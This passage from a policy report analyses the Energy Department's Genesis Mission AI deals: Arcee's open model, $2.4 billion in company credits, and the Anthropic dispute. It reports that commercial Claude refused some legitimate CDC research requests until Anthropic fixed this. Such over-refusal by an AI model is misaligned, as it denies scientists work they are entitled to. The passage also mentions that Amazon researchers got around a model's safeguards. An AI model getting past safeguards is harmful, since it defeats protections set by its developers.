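There is less evidence on quality. Trinity's preview version processed 3.37 trillion tokens in two months on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models. That made it one of the most-used American open models there, but developers also choose models for their price. The Decoder found more relevant evidence in Arcee's technical report. The company ran out of time on the computers and had to cut short the post-training for tool use and long tasks, the skills Genesis-Science-1 needs most. It called the resulting version preliminary.

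A small supplier is also more likely to fail, be bought or change direction. If Arcee disappeared, DOE could keep using Genesis-Science-1 because its weights are open, but it would have to find someone else to train the next model. DOE's staff will have learned a lot about building tasks and judging results, but much less about how to keep a training run going, which Argonne started AuroraGPT in large part to learn.

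### Agreements, credits and cash

DOE has announced partnerships with many other companies, but most involve fewer commitments than Arcee's. In December 2025 it signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI, NVIDIA and AMD. They had expressed interest or already had projects with the laboratories, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). Such memorandums normally record an intention to cooperate and don't oblige anyone to spend money. Anthropic described what might follow from its memorandum as "potential future arrangements". Neither Arcee nor Reflection was on the list.

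In February 2026 DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to turn such intentions into projects. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026), the consortium has working groups on models, data, computing and robotics, and RTI International, a non-profit research institute, runs it through a DOE intermediary called TechWerx.

Larger commitments followed on 8 October, when 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion to the consortium, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). NVIDIA promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, promised the remaining $700 million.

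The $2.4 billion consists of AI tools and computing credits, and none of the announced amounts is identified as cash. A credit lets a scientist use a company's product up to a stated value, but a laboratory can't use it to pay a physicist to label old measurements or to raise an engineer's salary. A credit also costs the company less than its face value, since the company sets the price and may have spare capacity.

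If all $2.4 billion were computing time at $3 to $5 per chip-hour, it would pay for 15 to 25 training runs of 10^26 operations, but DOE can't use it that way. Eleven companies hold separate shares, some of the value is in software, and credits for using OpenAI's models don't give a laboratory chips to train its own. A few hundred million dollars of NVIDIA or AMD computing in one place, for several months, would be more useful to a training project than the whole sum spread across hundreds of small projects.

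DOE's own contribution is smaller but more flexible, because it can pay for people as well as machines. Its $320 million for the platform and $293 million for research teams together come to about a quarter of the credits' face value. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply for the research money. When DOE announced the first 278 team awards in the summer of 2026, FedScoop found that more companies were taking part than universities, laboratories or non-profits.

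### The dispute with Anthropic

The best test of this dependence so far is a dispute that began with a military contract. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not drop its terms barring use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

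The laboratories had no part in this argument, but many of their staff used Claude. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that it was available across Livermore and in use at Berkeley Lab, and FedScoop reported that Idaho National Laboratory was trying it for coding. A week later, DOE's nuclear security agency told Salem that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). DOE didn't answer FedScoop's questions about how it would phase Claude out.

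Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also set aside the steps agencies had taken to carry out the president's order. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge in a parallel case and found that Hegseth had acted reasonably. The California case was still under appeal in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, which also lists DOE among the defendants.

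There seems to be no public evidence that any laboratory scientist lost access to Claude. Trump had allowed a six-month phase-out, and Lin's first ruling came less than a month into it. By October Anthropic was among the companies offering credits to Genesis. So the dispute may have done the laboratories little direct harm, though for several months it would have been unwise to start a long project that relied on Claude.

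A second episode definitely interrupted service. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said this forced it to take both models down for everyone. According to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the company restored Fable 5 on 30 June and Mythos 5 only for a few government-approved American organisations. OpenAI had also temporarily limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request. Any laboratory that had begun using the two Claude models had to manage without them for 18 days, although it could have gone back to older ones.

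### Would holding the weights have helped?

Holding the weights protects a laboratory from the company more than from the government. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the government has deployed it in a national security system. The company's limits on military use were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. A supplier would likewise be unable to interfere with a laboratory's own copy, except through a contract or a court.

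A presidential order against all use of a company's technology would also cover a copy held at a laboratory. In June, a copy of Fable 5 at Livermore would have kept running, but the rule against foreign nationals would still have applied to some of the people who wanted to use it. A model that DOE had trained itself would be safer from such a political quarrel, which is a better argument for Genesis-Science-1 than most of those its sponsors make. An American open-weight model would also be safer, because there would be no single supplier to punish.

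The risk of losing a supplier is only a modest argument for training at a laboratory, because using several suppliers gives much of the same protection for far less money. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Defense Department had many other vendors. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. A laboratory can reduce that retraining by building its tools to work with several models, as Berkeley Lab did with its accelerator assistant. DOE similarly required products made for Genesis to be "architecture-agnostic", meaning not tied to one design of hardware or software.

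Even the strongest available model may refuse legitimate research requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Scientists who study pathogens or reactor fuel could easily have the same problem, and with a closed model they would have to wait for the company to fix it. With open weights, they could retrain the model themselves, but anyone else could retrain it too.

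### Price and intellectual property

Companies are offering very low introductory prices. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, and the October credits will cost the laboratories nothing while they last. Once thousands of scientists have organised their work around a product, its maker can charge much more, and DOE will have to pay or accept the disruption of switching. DOE could reduce this risk by agreeing on the later price before it accepts the credits, while several companies still want its business.

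Intellectual property was one of Lockwood's main worries in 2024. He described DOE's usual research partnerships as modest sums that come with a lot of oversight, reporting and "wrangling" over who owns the results, and he doubted a company with billions of dollars of private money would bother with them. He also thought the two sides could divide the credit, for instance if DOE came up with ideas and companies turned them into products.

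Genesis-Science-1 avoids some of the wrangling, because neither side will have exclusive use of the published weights. But Arcee can apply what it learns from building the model to products for banks and hospitals, so DOE is in effect helping to train a supplier. That is a fair exchange only if DOE gets a good open model.

### Why would an AI company need the Energy Department?

Lockwood asked DOE this question in 2024 and thought the department had no obvious answer. He divided technology companies into those that help customers achieve their goals, such as AMD and IBM, and those that want to change the world directly, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies in the first group sell computers, while AI developers need computers for themselves. Lockwood quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that the company turned away customers who wanted chips for training because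 it needed the chips to run models. Lockwood thought that if DOE wanted such companies as partners, it would have to help them achieve their goals.

The later deals partly support his view. The two chip makers, NVIDIA and AMD, promised $1.5 billion of the $2.4 billion in credits, and both gain if scientists learn to work on their hardware. OpenAI promised about 8 per cent of the total. However, he seems to have underestimated how much AI developers would want to work with the laboratories. OpenAI put its model weights on a government machine, and Anthropic spent years working with DOE. They may want difficult problems to test their models on, or the prestige of helping weapons scientists. After the events of 2026, they also have an obvious reason to be useful to a government that can restrict their products overnight.

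DOE has a few things that money can't easily buy, most clearly its knowledge of nuclear weapons. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, reported that Anthropic relied on the laboratories' help to build its filter for dangerous questions. DOE can also test a model's predictions on X-ray sources and reactors that no AI company owns. Lockwood added public trust to this list, because the department has spent decades managing nuclear fission, which is both useful and dangerous.

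These assets give DOE some bargaining power, and it could use more of that power to gain experience in training large models. Arcee needs the laboratories' workbenches and their scientists' time. In exchange, DOE could ask for five or ten laboratory engineers to join the team that trains the next Genesis model. They would work on a large training run without DOE having to pay for its own.
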